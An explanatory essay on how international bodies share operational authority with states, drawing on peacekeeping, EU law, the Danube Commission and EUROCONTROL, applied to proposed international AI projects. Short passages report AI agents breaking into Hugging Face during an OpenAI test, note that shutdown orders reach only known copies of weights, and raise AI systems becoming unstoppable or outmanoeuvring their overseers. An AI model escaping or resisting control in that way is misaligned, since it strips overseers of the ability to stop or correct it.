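# International bodies that run AI systems while states keep ultimate control

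## Operational authority and ultimate control: the terms and the question

International organisations are bodies that states create by agreement to do something jointly. Some of them run an activity day to day, while states keep the power to end it, redirect it or take it back. United Nations peacekeeping is the most familiar example. The UN's force commander might tell a Nepalese battalion which road to patrol, but Nepal pays the soldiers, punishes those who commit crimes, and can withdraw the battalion.

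International bodies have worked under similar divisions of authority when they governed territories, managed rivers and airspace, and ran satellite networks. Some writers on AI policy now propose international bodies that would train or run the most capable AI systems, but it is unclear whether states would keep ultimate control over such a body. None exists, so any answer has to draw on the proposals, precedents and how governments treat private AI laboratories.

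### Who commands a peacekeeper

The United Nations policy *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (2019) defines "United Nations operational authority" as the authority that member states transfer to the UN to use their contingents for mandated tasks. The Secretary-General holds this authority under the Security Council and passes it to the head of each mission. The force commander, who serves under the head of mission, can assign tasks and objectives to national units but needs the head of mission's agreement for major operations. Operational authority is full authority to issue operational directives within the Security Council's mandate, the mission's geographic area and an agreed period. A state that wants its contingent back early must give adequate notice, but the definition does not require the UN's consent. The policy was due for review in 2021,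 but the United Nations training text *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (2025) still names it as the governing policy.

The contributing state keeps "administrative control", which covers matters such as pay, benefits and supply. A national contingent commander exercises this control inside the mission area, alongside the UN chain of command. The state also keeps the sole power to punish its soldiers, though the UN may make a preliminary inquiry into misconduct, investigate if the state fails to start in time, and send a soldier home early.

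In exchange, soldiers under UN command must not act on national instructions. A soldier who receives an order from his capital must report it to his UN superiors at once. If the order conflicts with the UN's own, the mission reports it to headquarters, which takes the matter up with the government concerned. This remedy is diplomatic and fairly weak. The UN even allows a national commander to refer a dispute to his capital if he thinks the mission is using his unit in a way that clashes with national doctrine, and neither the force commander nor the head of mission settles it.

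NATO has more precise terms for the same arrangement. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), *full command* covers every aspect of operations and administration and "exists only within national services". An alliance commander gets one of two lesser grades of authority. *Operational command* lets the commander assign missions, deploy units and reassign forces. *Operational control* lets the commander direct forces towards specific missions, usually limited by function, time or location, but not split units and use the parts separately. Under either grade, the nations that sent the soldiers keep full command of them, including discipline. Nations can also attach caveats, which are restrictions that stop a commander from using a unit fully in line with the agreed plan.

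**Operational authority**, a military term applied here to any activity, is the power to direct the activity day by day within a mandate that someone else has set. **Ultimate control** is the final say over the activity. *Conferral* is the act by which states give powers to an organisation, and the lawyer Dan Sarooshi divides it into agency, delegation and transfer. *Residual authority* is what states keep afterwards, whether or not they use it, such as Nepal's right to recall its battalion.

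### Three tests of the final say

"The final say" is vague unless we specify how someone would exercise it. The legal test is who may lawfully take the powers back. The physical test is who can in fact stop the activity or seize what it runs on. The political test is who sets the body's aims and appoints its heads.

In peacekeeping, different parties pass these tests. For a single contingent, the contributing state passes the legal test because it may withdraw on notice, and it has a strong claim on the physical test because the soldiers and their officers are its own. For the mission as a whole, the Security Council has a stronger claim than any contributing state. It establishes the mission, writes the mandate and sets the political objectives, while the General Assembly approves the funding. A state with a thousand soldiers in the field may have no seat on the Council. The physical test,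 applied to the whole mission, may instead favour the *host state*, on whose territory the organisation's premises, staff or machines are located, and whose army may be larger than the mission.

Lawyers use a confusingly similar phrase, *ultimate authority and control*, for a narrower purpose. When a peacekeeper injures someone, a court has to decide whether to treat the act as a state's, the organisation's or both. This step is called *attribution*. Under the *effective control* test, courts attribute the act to whoever in fact directed the particular conduct. Under the *ultimate authority and control* test, which the European Court of Human Rights used in 2007, they attribute it to whoever kept the final say, even though others held operational command. Both tests determine who answers for something that has already happened. Ultimate control in the broader sense concerns who could stop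 or redirect what happens next, and a court may well find that one party answers for an act that another could have prevented.

Legal theory does not settle which party should prevail. In *An Introduction to International Organizations Law*, Klabbers describes the dominant theory, functionalism, which holds that organisations exist to exercise functions delegated by their member states. Even within that theory, he finds a standing tension between state sovereignty and the interests of the wider community. One example is the dispute over whether an organisation has only the powers that states conferred on it or also has implied powers. Klabbers thinks the tension cannot be resolved in the abstract, though lawyers often find workable compromises. He also complains that functionalism has led his discipline to overlook whatever falls outside the relation between an organisation and its members,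 such as *territorial administration*, the government of a territory by an international body in place of local authorities or above them.

### What running AI consists of

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *model weights*. A developer trains the model by passing data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Deploying the model means loading the finished weights onto chips and letting people or other software use it. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can deploy the model.

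An organisation that runs AI needs chips, data centres to house them, electricity, model weights, and staff with the skills to operate them. It also has to decide whether to train a model, deploy it and shut it down. States could hand over all of these resources and decisions or only some. They might, for example, lend a body their chips for one agreed training run and forbid any other use, which would resemble NATO's operational control more than its operational command.

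Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concentrates on *frontier training runs*, those at or near the largest scale so far. Developers measure that scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) took about $2 \times 10^{25}$, ten thousand times as much. He wrote that another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, five gigawatts of power (the demand of a city of a million people) and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. These are projections, and Belfield says his proposals would lose much of their purpose if scaling stopped producing gains, if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread training over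 many sites.

The result of the physical test depends a good deal on the component. A government can find a five-gigawatt site on its territory, cut off its power or send in police. Chips also give leverage to the states where their makers are based, because so few firms make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states restrict nuclear exports.

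The weights are much harder to keep control of, because they are a file and a stolen copy works as well as the original. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for them. A developer at the third level could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, but keeping out a hostile state requires the top levels. According to Belfield, no company met even the third level in 2024.

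The comparison with soldiers is weaker here. When Nepal recalls its battalion, the mission loses those troops, but a state that withdrew its chips from a joint AI project would leave the weights behind. Anyone with a copy could load them onto other chips. A shutdown order has the same weakness, since it reaches only the copies whose location is known.

### Rule-setters, inspectorates and operating bodies

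An **operating body** is an international organisation that itself runs an activity, in this case training or deploying AI. Most proposed international institutions for AI are not operating bodies. Some would set rules for those who train or deploy AI, and some would inspect them. Belfield proposes four institutions that together cover rule-setting, inspection and operation.

Belfield starts with national regulation. Each state would require companies to give notice of frontier training runs, assess their risks (and perhaps obtain approval) beforehand, report how they use large data centres, and pass independent tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonise the national regimes and monitor compliance, eventually through audits and inspections of data centres. It would mainly be an inspectorate, though Belfield also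 wants it to promote research and share benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their national regimes.

The remaining proposal is the operating body, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would carry out frontier training runs itself, at facilities with extensive security controls. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that it could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology companies or by a single state. But American leadership is part of the design. On the political test, one member would start with most of the control, and the allies' share would depend on terms that they had yet to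 negotiate. (Other writers want an operating body with a broader base, among them the designers of MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium, and the research group Forethought, which has drafted a treaty.)

In all four cases, the incentive to take part is access to advanced chips. Whoever can grant that access can presumably also withhold it, which gives the chip-producing states leverage over the institutions they join.

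The difference between inspecting and operating matters most when something goes wrong. If a company shuts an inspector out of a data centre, the inspector reports it, and governments deal with the company. An operating body has the passwords and the staff, so if it refuses an instruction, its member states have to find another way to control the machines.

### How things stand in December 2026

No international organisation trains or deploys frontier AI. The new international institutions of the past two years advise or convene.

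Caracol's *ONU busca crear un mecanismo internacional para controlar los riesgos* (2026) describes the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members study the technology's opportunities and risks. The panel published its first thematic brief in September, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, on the three conditions that had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief raised the fear that humans may one day be unable to stop such systems, in which case nobody would pass the physical test. The panel can issue warnings but has no power to halt anything, and neither does the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which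 is a forum for discussion.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the US text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. Both say the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would also compare practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which reports his account,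 mentions no joint institution.

Other developments in the autumn support the same conclusion. In October the UN's disarmament research institute announced a forum on military AI, and the industry guidelines it is preparing are voluntary (Boston 25 News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to build a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said there that the framework should help each country develop its own ways of evaluating and managing risk (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). Even if Guterres got all he asked for, the result would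 be common rules and some oversight, with AI still in the hands of those who run it now. He may not get it, since at the General Assembly in September Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

### Three views

There are three views on who would have ultimate control if states created an international body to run AI systems. The first is that states would always keep it, because they can take back any authority they confer and they hold the territory, the police and the money. The second is that the body could have ultimate control within its field if states bound themselves so firmly that no member could override it alone. The third is that the legal arrangements matter little, because whoever runs very capable AI gains ultimate control by being able to use it to resist or outmanoeuvre everyone else.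 These views disagree on four questions. Did day-to-day authority turn into ultimate control when international bodies governed territory? Could the host state seize an AI project's facilities or switch them off? Could votes, shutdown switches and *divided keys* (decryption keys split into shares, so that a set number of holders must act together to use them) keep control shared once a system was running? And who would be responsible for harm the system caused if one party operated it and another had ultimate control?

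## The view that states always keep the last word

People who hold this view argue that states give an international organisation its powers and can take them back. The organisation has no territory, population or tax base of its own, and governments negotiated the founding treaty that sets out what it may do.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has given this view a good deal of support in two advisory opinions quoted by Sarooshi (2014) in *International Organizations*. In 1949 the Court held that the UN could bring international claims in its own name, but that this did not make it a state, still less a "super-State". In 1996 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court declined to answer because the question lay outside the WHO's field. It explained that states have a general competence to act, while organisations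 have only the powers that states give them for a common purpose.

The lawyer J. Delbrück raised a technical objection to this view. He argued that member states had never delegated the UN Security Council's enforcement powers, because those powers came from the UN Charter itself. Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, finds this overly formalistic. The members used the Charter to give the Council its powers, and in Article 24 they "confer" the main responsibility for peace on the Council and agree that it acts on their behalf.

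States can also withhold the resources an international body needs to use its powers. The UN Charter's drafters expected members to make armed forces available to the Security Council under Article 43, but the members never did. *The Essentially Contested Nature of the Concept of Sovereignty* (Sarooshi, 2004) explains that the Council therefore has to authorise states or regional organisations to use force on its behalf. An AI body with full legal authority over frontier training would depend on its members in much the same way if it had to borrow all its chips from them.

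### Agency, delegation and transfer

Whether a state has only lent a power depends on the terms. Sarooshi measures how far a state has given a power away by asking whether the state can lawfully revoke it, how much control the state keeps over its use, and whether the state may still use the power itself. The kind of power does not matter, so states could confer a power to train AI in any of the forms below, just as they could a power to judge disputes or issue regulations.

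| Form of conferral | Can one state revoke it alone? | Does the state direct the organisation? | Do the results bind the state? | May the state still use the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes, at any time | Yes | Yes, within the authority it gave | Yes |
| Delegation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Partial transfer | No | No | Yes, under international law | No |
| Full transfer | No | No | Yes, and directly within its domestic law | No |

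Agency fits the idea of a loan best. An agent acts for someone else, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position towards third parties. Under some World Bank loan agreements, for example, the Bank buys and converts currency on the borrowing country's behalf. The agent and principal must be separate legal persons, both must consent, and the principal must control what the agent does.

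A state can end an agency relationship at any time, even if it signed a treaty calling the relationship irrevocable. Sarooshi reasons that an agent takes on obligations in the state's name, so those obligations have to reflect what the state wants at the time. Ending the relationship may breach the treaty, and the state may have to answer for it, but the agent still loses its authority.

It is hard to show that an organisation is its members' agent, though. The International Tin Council, which tried to steady the price of tin, collapsed in the 1980s owing large sums, and its creditors sued the member states in the English courts. They argued that the members had controlled the Council through their votes, so it must have been trading as their agent. The courts rejected this argument because shareholders do not become the principals in a company's contracts by controlling it, and the judges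 saw no reason to treat the Council's members differently.

Sarooshi draws from these cases a general presumption that states do not make an organisation their agent by joining it. Unless the members have expressly agreed to an agency, proving one requires evidence that a state gave the organisation an instruction outside the treaty's procedures and that the organisation followed it. His likely example is the Italian contingent in the UN force in Somalia in the 1990s, which seems to have taken orders from Rome instead of the UN commander. An AI laboratory run by a board of member states would presumably be more like the Tin Council. Its members could vote on the board, but they would not have a principal's right to withdraw immediately.

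Sarooshi describes delegation as a conferral of power that a state can revoke on its own but cannot direct while it lasts. The state can keep using the power itself, and the organisation's decisions do not bind it. He gives the UN as an example, though the fit is imperfect because Article 25 of the Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. He allows that a single relationship can mix delegation with transfer. He advises negotiators to delegate where they can, since a state that transfers a power may be bound by decisions that conflict with its other treaties.

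Sarooshi defines a transfer of powers as legally irrevocable, which seems to contradict the view that states can always take their powers back. In a partial transfer, international law requires the state to obey the organisation's decisions, as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must when its panels rule on a dispute. In a full transfer, the decisions also take effect inside the state without new domestic legislation. EU regulations work this way, and citizens can rely on them in national courts.

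A defender of the view can reply that even in these cases states remain free to leave. Any WTO member may leave on six months' notice. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since 2009, lets a member leave the EU, as the United Kingdom did in January 2020. "Irrevocable" therefore seems too strong for Sarooshi's best examples. Although a member cannot take back a single power, such as trade policy, while staying in, it can take back all of them by leaving.

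### Croatia's request and Cambodia's loan

A state can take back authority from an international body only if it granted that authority. In 1995 Croatia and local Serb leaders agreed to ask the Security Council for a temporary UN administration of Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia that Serb forces had held. Although Croatia had agreed, the Council set up the administration in January 1996 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and does not require the consent of the state concerned.

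By mid-1997 the UN had held local elections, and Croatia wanted the administration to end at once. The Council extended it by six months over Croatia's strong objections and closed it in January 1998, when it judged the work done. Sarooshi concludes that Croatia had only made a request. The Council was using powers it already had, so Croatia had nothing to revoke. (The UN's later administration of Kosovo also rested on Chapter VII.)

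Under the Paris accords of 1991, a council of the rival Cambodian factions delegated powers of government to the UN. The Security Council accepted these powers without invoking Chapter VII and limited the UN mission to what the accords allowed. The mission had to follow any "advice" that all the factions agreed on, provided it was consistent with the accords.

Two UN administrations could therefore hold similar powers over a country even if the country's legal right to direct or expel them differed greatly. The Croatian case is consistent with the view that states keep the last word, but the states that had it were the members of the Security Council rather than Croatia. "States keep control" can mean that each state controls the powers it conferred, or that some group of states controls the organisation. The view is much more plausible in the second sense.

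### A national court that reserves judgment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has made the best-known legal claim that a single state keeps the last word. In its Maastricht judgment of October 1993, the court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty that created the European Union, but held that EU law applied in Germany only because the German parliament had passed a statute applying it. If an EU institution went beyond the powers in that statute, its act would not bind anyone in Germany, and the court would decide for itself whether the institution had done so.

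The judges were partly protecting parliament from the government. Sarooshi points out that ministers speak for a state inside an international organisation, so conferring a power on the organisation can move decisions from the legislature to the executive. The court insisted that parliament specify the powers in a statute, which kept parliament in charge of how much power Germany gave away. The court also kept the right to check EU acts against the fundamental rights in the German constitution.

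For decades the court never found that an EU body had exceeded its powers. Its 2010 *Honeywell* decision made such a finding harder to reach. The breach would have to be obvious and shift power significantly from the member states to the EU, and the EU's Court of Justice would first need a chance to rule.

On 5 May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found for the first time that EU institutions had exceeded their powers. The case concerned the European Central Bank (ECB), which had been buying government bonds since 2015 to raise inflation towards its target. The total had passed €2 trillion. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the programme in 2018. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that this ruling was beyond the Court of Justice's powers because it had not properly examined whether the programme was proportionate. They also held that the ECB had not shown that it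 had weighed its monetary aim against the effects on savers, house prices and the wider economy. They ordered Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB supplied that assessment.

The dispute ended with the Bundesbank still buying bonds. The ECB let it give the German authorities documents explaining the ECB's reasoning, and in July 2020 the German parliament voted that they were good enough. The complainants asked the court to enforce its ruling, and in April 2021 it refused. The European Commission then opened proceedings against Germany for breaching EU law. It closed them in December 2021, after the German government formally accepted the primacy of EU law and promised to use every means at its disposal to avoid a repeat.

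This is decent but not conclusive evidence for the view that powers are on loan. The German court couldn't give orders to the ECB, but it could order the Bundesbank to withdraw. The Bundesbank was the ECB's largest shareholder, so the threat was serious enough to get the documents handed over. But nobody found out what would have happened if the ECB had refused. The German court had the final say under German constitutional law and the Court of Justice had it under EU law, and both sides avoided testing which would prevail.

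Sarooshi treats sovereignty as an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people disagree about what counts as sovereignty as well as about who has it. He sees no reason why a definition worked out within a state should automatically prevail over one worked out within an international organisation. If he is right, a national court's claim to the last word doesn't by itself establish that the court has it.

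### Leaving, and refusing to pay

The political argument relies less on courts. A government that dislikes what an organisation is doing can leave, stop paying or block its appointments.

In a large example, President Trump signed a memorandum on 7 January 2026 withdrawing the United States from 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties that Are Contrary to the Interests of the United States* covered 31 UN entities and 35 bodies outside the UN system, including the UN's climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Many of the UN entities are offices or programmes that a state cannot resign from separately, so the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN entities as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows.

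The United States' withdrawal from the WHO, which an earlier order had begun, took effect the same month. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for that year. The United States left with dues outstanding. The WHO could object to this but could not make the country stay.

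Control over funding also gives states influence while they remain members. In 1993 the Security Council created a tribunal to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia and stated that the UN's regular budget would pay for it. The General Assembly refused to approve this. As Sarooshi notes, the Charter leaves the budget to the Assembly, where every member has a vote, so even the Security Council, the UN's most powerful organ, needed the wider membership's agreement to spend anything.

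One large contributor can do a lot of damage to an international body without getting what it wants. The UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, admitted Palestine as a member in 2011. American law forbade funding for any UN agency that did this, so the United States stopped paying its share, which was 22% of the budget. UNESCO had to make deep cuts, but Palestine stayed a member.

Blocking appointments can be more effective. The WTO's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes, and its members serve fixed terms. The United States refused to agree to replacements, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal. No state revoked anything, and the treaty did not change. On the political test of ultimate control, this is probably the best evidence for the view. But it depended on the rule that WTO members make these appointments by consensus, since under majority voting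 the United States would have been outvoted.

### When the right to revoke is worth little

The main objection to this view is that a state may lose a lot by using its right to take a power back, or may recover much less than it gave up.

One problem is that the terms on which states lend powers to an international body can change if they don't object. The UN Charter appears to require all five permanent members of the Security Council to vote for important decisions, since it asks for their "concurring votes", but in practice the Council lets a decision pass when one of them abstains. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted this practice because UN members generally had. Sarooshi argues that the members had in effect amended the Charter by failing to object. He also suggests that a single unchallenged decision can be enough, provided that states knew about it and had somewhere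 to protest.

NATO is another case. Its council made two decisions in August 1993 that became the basis for enforcement action in Bosnia, well outside the area its founding treaty covered. Klabbers observes that strict defenders of state sovereignty do not easily accept implied powers, and examples like these show why. Sarooshi admits that smaller states often lack the resources to keep track of everything their organisations decide. This would be harder still with an AI body, because many of its important decisions would be technical. A government with two AI specialists might not realise that a change to a training plan had widened the body's mandate.

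A state that leaves an international body can also lose access to things it helped build. Britain had contributed to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and British firms had built parts of it. When Britain left the EU, the satellites stayed with the EU, and Britain lost its guaranteed access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments. Britain regained its full legal freedom and began planning a system of its own, at an estimated cost of several billion pounds, but it ended the programme in 2020.

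An organisation also keeps running after a state leaves it. The members acting together can usually close an organisation, as the members of the League of Nations did in 1946, but one member can normally end only its own participation. If a state objects to what the organisation is doing to the rest of the world, leaving may even make things worse, because the state loses its vote while the activity continues.

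### A state leaves an AI treaty

Suppose a group of states signs a treaty giving a joint body the sole right to train AI models using more than $10^{27}$ FLOP, about fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4. Members must refuse to license larger training runs at home. They may leave on twelve months' notice, the same notice that general treaty law requires when a treaty has no exit clause but a right to leave is implied. No such treaty exists, and the figures that follow are illustrative.

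In Sarooshi's terms, this arrangement is close to a partial transfer of powers while it lasts. Members cannot direct the body individually, its exclusive right binds them, and they may not use the power themselves. The exit clause makes the transfer revocable. If states only ever lend their powers, that clause should be enough to give each member the last word.

A member unhappy with how the body is using its models can give notice to leave. The treaty still binds it for the next year. After it leaves, it has legally recovered every power it conferred on the body, and its government can license domestic companies to train models of any size.

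It still has to train a model. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP needs

$$\frac{10^{27}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ chip-seconds},$$

or about 29 million chip-days. With 100,000 chips the run would take some 290 days. The state would therefore have its first model about 21 months after giving notice, and only if the chips, buildings and power supply were ready on the day it left.

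The joint body would have kept scaling up its training in the meantime. Belfield thought the largest training runs could grow ten-thousandfold between 2023 and 2030, which is a little under fourfold a year. If the body's largest run used $10^{27}$ FLOP when the state gave notice and its runs grew at that rate, they would use about $10^{28}$ by the time the state reached $10^{27}$. The gap would be shorter if the state had more chips and longer if it lacked trained staff.

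Staff could well be the harder problem for a state that leaves. The engineers work for the body, and international organisations commonly forbid their employees to take instructions from national governments. The state therefore couldn't order its citizens home, though it could offer them jobs. It also wouldn't get the model weights, since the treaty gives a departing state no claim to them.

The negotiators could change this by promising every departing member a copy of the weights. That would make the right to leave much more valuable, perhaps too valuable, because any member could get a private copy of the most capable model in the world by resigning. The treaty would then spread the technology it was meant to keep in one place, so the other members would have good reason to refuse such a clause.

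The same exit clause would also give some members more bargaining power than others. A state that makes advanced chips or has a large AI industry could credibly threaten to leave. It might never need to do so, because the other members would make concessions first. If the body's data centres were on its territory, it might also be able to seize them. A state with none of these assets would have the same treaty right to leave, but the body could carry on without it.

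Leaving would also become harder over time. In the first year of the treaty, a departing state could rehire teams that had only recently stopped training large models. After ten years those people would have moved on, their data centres would be obsolete, and a generation of engineers would have learned the work inside the joint body. The state could still leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to rebuild its own programme almost from scratch.

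## The view that an international body can have the last word within its field

People who hold the second view accept that states create international organisations and can close them by acting together. But they think an organisation with a limited job can overrule any single state on matters within that job, even on the state's own territory. For example, it might have the last word on shipping but no say over schools or the army. The best legal support for this view comes from a dispute about the Danube.

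### A river commission with its own police

The peace treaty that ended the Crimean War in 1856 set up the European Commission of the Danube to keep the river's mouths open to ships of all nations. The founding powers gave the Commission two years but kept renewing it, and it gained powers that no river commission has today. Among them, according to Miron (2014) in *The Modernity of the 1927 PCIJ Advisory Opinion*, were the powers to set taxes, run its own vessels, police and courts, and punish people who broke its rules. Those rules bound individuals directly, much as EU regulations do now. *The Danube Régime and the Belgrade Conference*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, adds that the Commission had its own flag and "did excellent work".

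When Romania became independent in 1878, the Commission was already operating on its territory. That year the Treaty of Berlin gave Romania a seat and extended the Commission's authority upstream to the port of Galatz. In 1883 the great powers met in London to extend it further, to Braila. They let Romania attend only as a consultant, and Romania refused to sign the resulting treaty. For decades the two sides relied on an unwritten arrangement for the stretch between Galatz and Braila.

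The arrangement broke down after the First World War. After two ships collided in the port of Galatz in 1921, the Commission's inspector of navigation used police and judicial powers over the case. Romania's delegate objected. Romania accepted that the Commission could keep the channel navigable and provide pilots on that stretch, but denied that it could make rules or try offenders there. The other three members (Britain, France and Italy) disagreed. Britain took the matter to the League of Nations in 1924. Romania refused a binding judgment, but agreed in 1926 to ask the League's court for an advisory opinion.

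The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) sided with the European Commission of the Danube by nine votes to one, holding that it had the same powers up to and including Braila as it had below Galatz. When two independent authorities share an area, the Court reasoned, the only way to tell their jurisdictions apart is to define the functions of each. The Commission was not a state, so it had only the functions that its statute gave it, but it could exercise them "to their full extent" unless the statute restricted it. Romania kept every power that did not conflict with those functions.

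Romania had suggested drawing lines across the river at the upper and lower ends of each port and leaving the water between them to Romanian officials. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this because ships would have passed in and out of the Commission's control during a single voyage. The Court instead divided authority by activity. The Commission alone had jurisdiction over a ship moving as part of its voyage, including into and out of port. Romania regulated moored ships, the quays, loading and the warehouses, but the Commission could still supervise Romania's conduct and intervene if Romanian measures obstructed navigation or favoured some flags over others.

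The judges had no evidence that the Commission had ever used this right to intervene. They held that the right existed anyway, because the Commission had a duty to keep navigation free and equal and could not perform it otherwise. Miron finds in the opinion the first hint of what lawyers now call implied powers, the rule that an organisation may do what its function requires even if its treaty does not say so. This part of the opinion is the most useful to defenders of the second view, because it means that a body with a narrow function can have quite broad powers.

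### Why Romania lost, and how it got its river back

Romania argued that all this infringed its sovereignty. The Court answered that a state does not lose sovereignty by accepting restrictions in a treaty. Romania had ratified both the Treaty of Versailles and the Danube statute of 1921, which confirmed the Commission's pre-war powers, so the judges did not have to decide whether the 1883 treaty bound Romania even though the powers had shut it out of the negotiations.

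Deputy-Judge Negulesco, a Romanian and the only dissenter, thought the Commission had no jurisdiction above Galatz. According to the International Water Law Project's *Case Relating to the Jurisdiction of the European Commission of the Danube*, he reasoned that Romania had tolerated some technical work there but had always objected when the Commission tried to exercise jurisdiction, and that such tolerance could not create a binding custom. The majority avoided this problem by relying on the later treaties, so the Court's opinion supports an international body's supremacy mainly over states that have consented to it.

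Romania could not lawfully take back the Commission's powers on its own, so the Commission and the states behind it had the stronger claim to ultimate control on the legal test. They also had a claim on the physical test, because the 1856 treaty allowed each founding state to station two light warships at the river's mouths. As for the political test, three of the four governments on the Commission after 1919 were foreign.

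Romania kept negotiating, and in August 1938 it signed an arrangement with Britain and France at Sinaia, according to the notes to the US State Department's *Special clauses relating to the Danube (Art. 346 to 353)*. Under the arrangement, the Romanian government and a new Romanian board took over the Commission's powers to make navigation rules, plan works, collect dues and try offences. Germany and Italy accepted it in March 1939, and it entered into force on 13 May.

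The Commission then existed largely on paper, and a conference in Belgrade ended it in August 1948. The Soviet Union and six Danubian states outvoted the United States, Britain and France by seven to three on every contested point. They created a much weaker commission and declared the older treaties void. The Western governments protested that a treaty can end only with the agreement of all its parties. They were probably right in law, but their protest had no effect. Germany and its allies had also abolished the Commission, in a peace treaty with Romania in May 1918, but the victorious Allies forced them to give this up in the armistice that November.

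Miron attributes the Commission's powers to a time when strong states did not treat weak ones as equals. Victorious states set up river commissions to secure their interests abroad, and the model did not survive once sovereign equality became the rule. This weakens the precedent but doesn't destroy it, because the Commission did lawfully overrule Romania within its field for a long time. It could do so only while Britain and France had the strength and the interest to back it on the lower Danube.

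### A lighthouse with two masters

The lighthouse at Cape Spartel in Morocco is a milder case. The Sultan ordered its construction and the Moroccan government paid for it, according to *Cap Spartel Lighthouse*, a history from IALA, the international organisation for aids to navigation. Keepers first lit it in October 1864. On 31 May 1865, Morocco and ten foreign states signed a convention that put the foreign states in charge of running it. The foreign states shared the cost of upkeep because Morocco had no merchant fleet to benefit from the light.

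Under the convention, the foreign representatives in Tangier directed the lighthouse, hired the keepers and set the rules. The Sultan kept ownership and sovereignty, flew the only flag on the tower and provided the armed guard. The parties agreed to respect the lighthouse's neutrality in wartime. After the first ten years, any party could withdraw by giving notice.

The international commission ran the Cape Spartel lighthouse, on Moroccan soil, for about ninety years. LONSEA's *International Commission of the Cape Spartel Light*, an entry in a database of League-era organisations, dates the commission's control from July 1865, and Archnet's *Cap Spartel Lighthouse* records that the light returned to Moroccan control after independence, which came in 1956.

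This shows that a body can operate something on a sovereign's land without claiming the land, but it is weaker evidence about who had the last word. The Sultan had the guards and a right to leave, so he could probably have taken the lighthouse back at any time after 1875. He had no reason to, because a working light helped everyone and gave nobody an advantage, which is hardly true of a powerful AI model.

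### Four states' upper airspace

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, runs a busier operation from Maastricht in the Netherlands. Its controllers direct civil aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. They handled about 1.9 million flights in 2019. A jet can cross Belgium in under twenty minutes, so a single centre avoids many handovers between national controllers.

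Under its founding convention of 1960, EUROCONTROL was to control the upper airspace of all six founding members. France and Britain kept theirs under national control, and the amended convention that took effect in 1986 no longer required members to hand over control. In November 1986 the other four founding members signed a separate agreement with EUROCONTROL, which is the legal basis for the Maastricht centre. EUROCONTROL had also opened centres at Karlsruhe and Shannon in the 1970s, but Germany and Ireland took them over.

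A controller at Maastricht has something close to the last word for a few minutes at a time. When two aircraft converge, no minister in Brussels or Berlin can sensibly second-guess the instruction to climb. But each government still has sovereignty over its airspace under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It can close that airspace in an emergency, restrict flights over particular areas and reserve blocks of sky for its air force. In late February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, all four governments closed their skies to Russian airlines. The centre had to apply those decisions and had no vote on them. (Liability for a controller's mistake is a separate legal question.)

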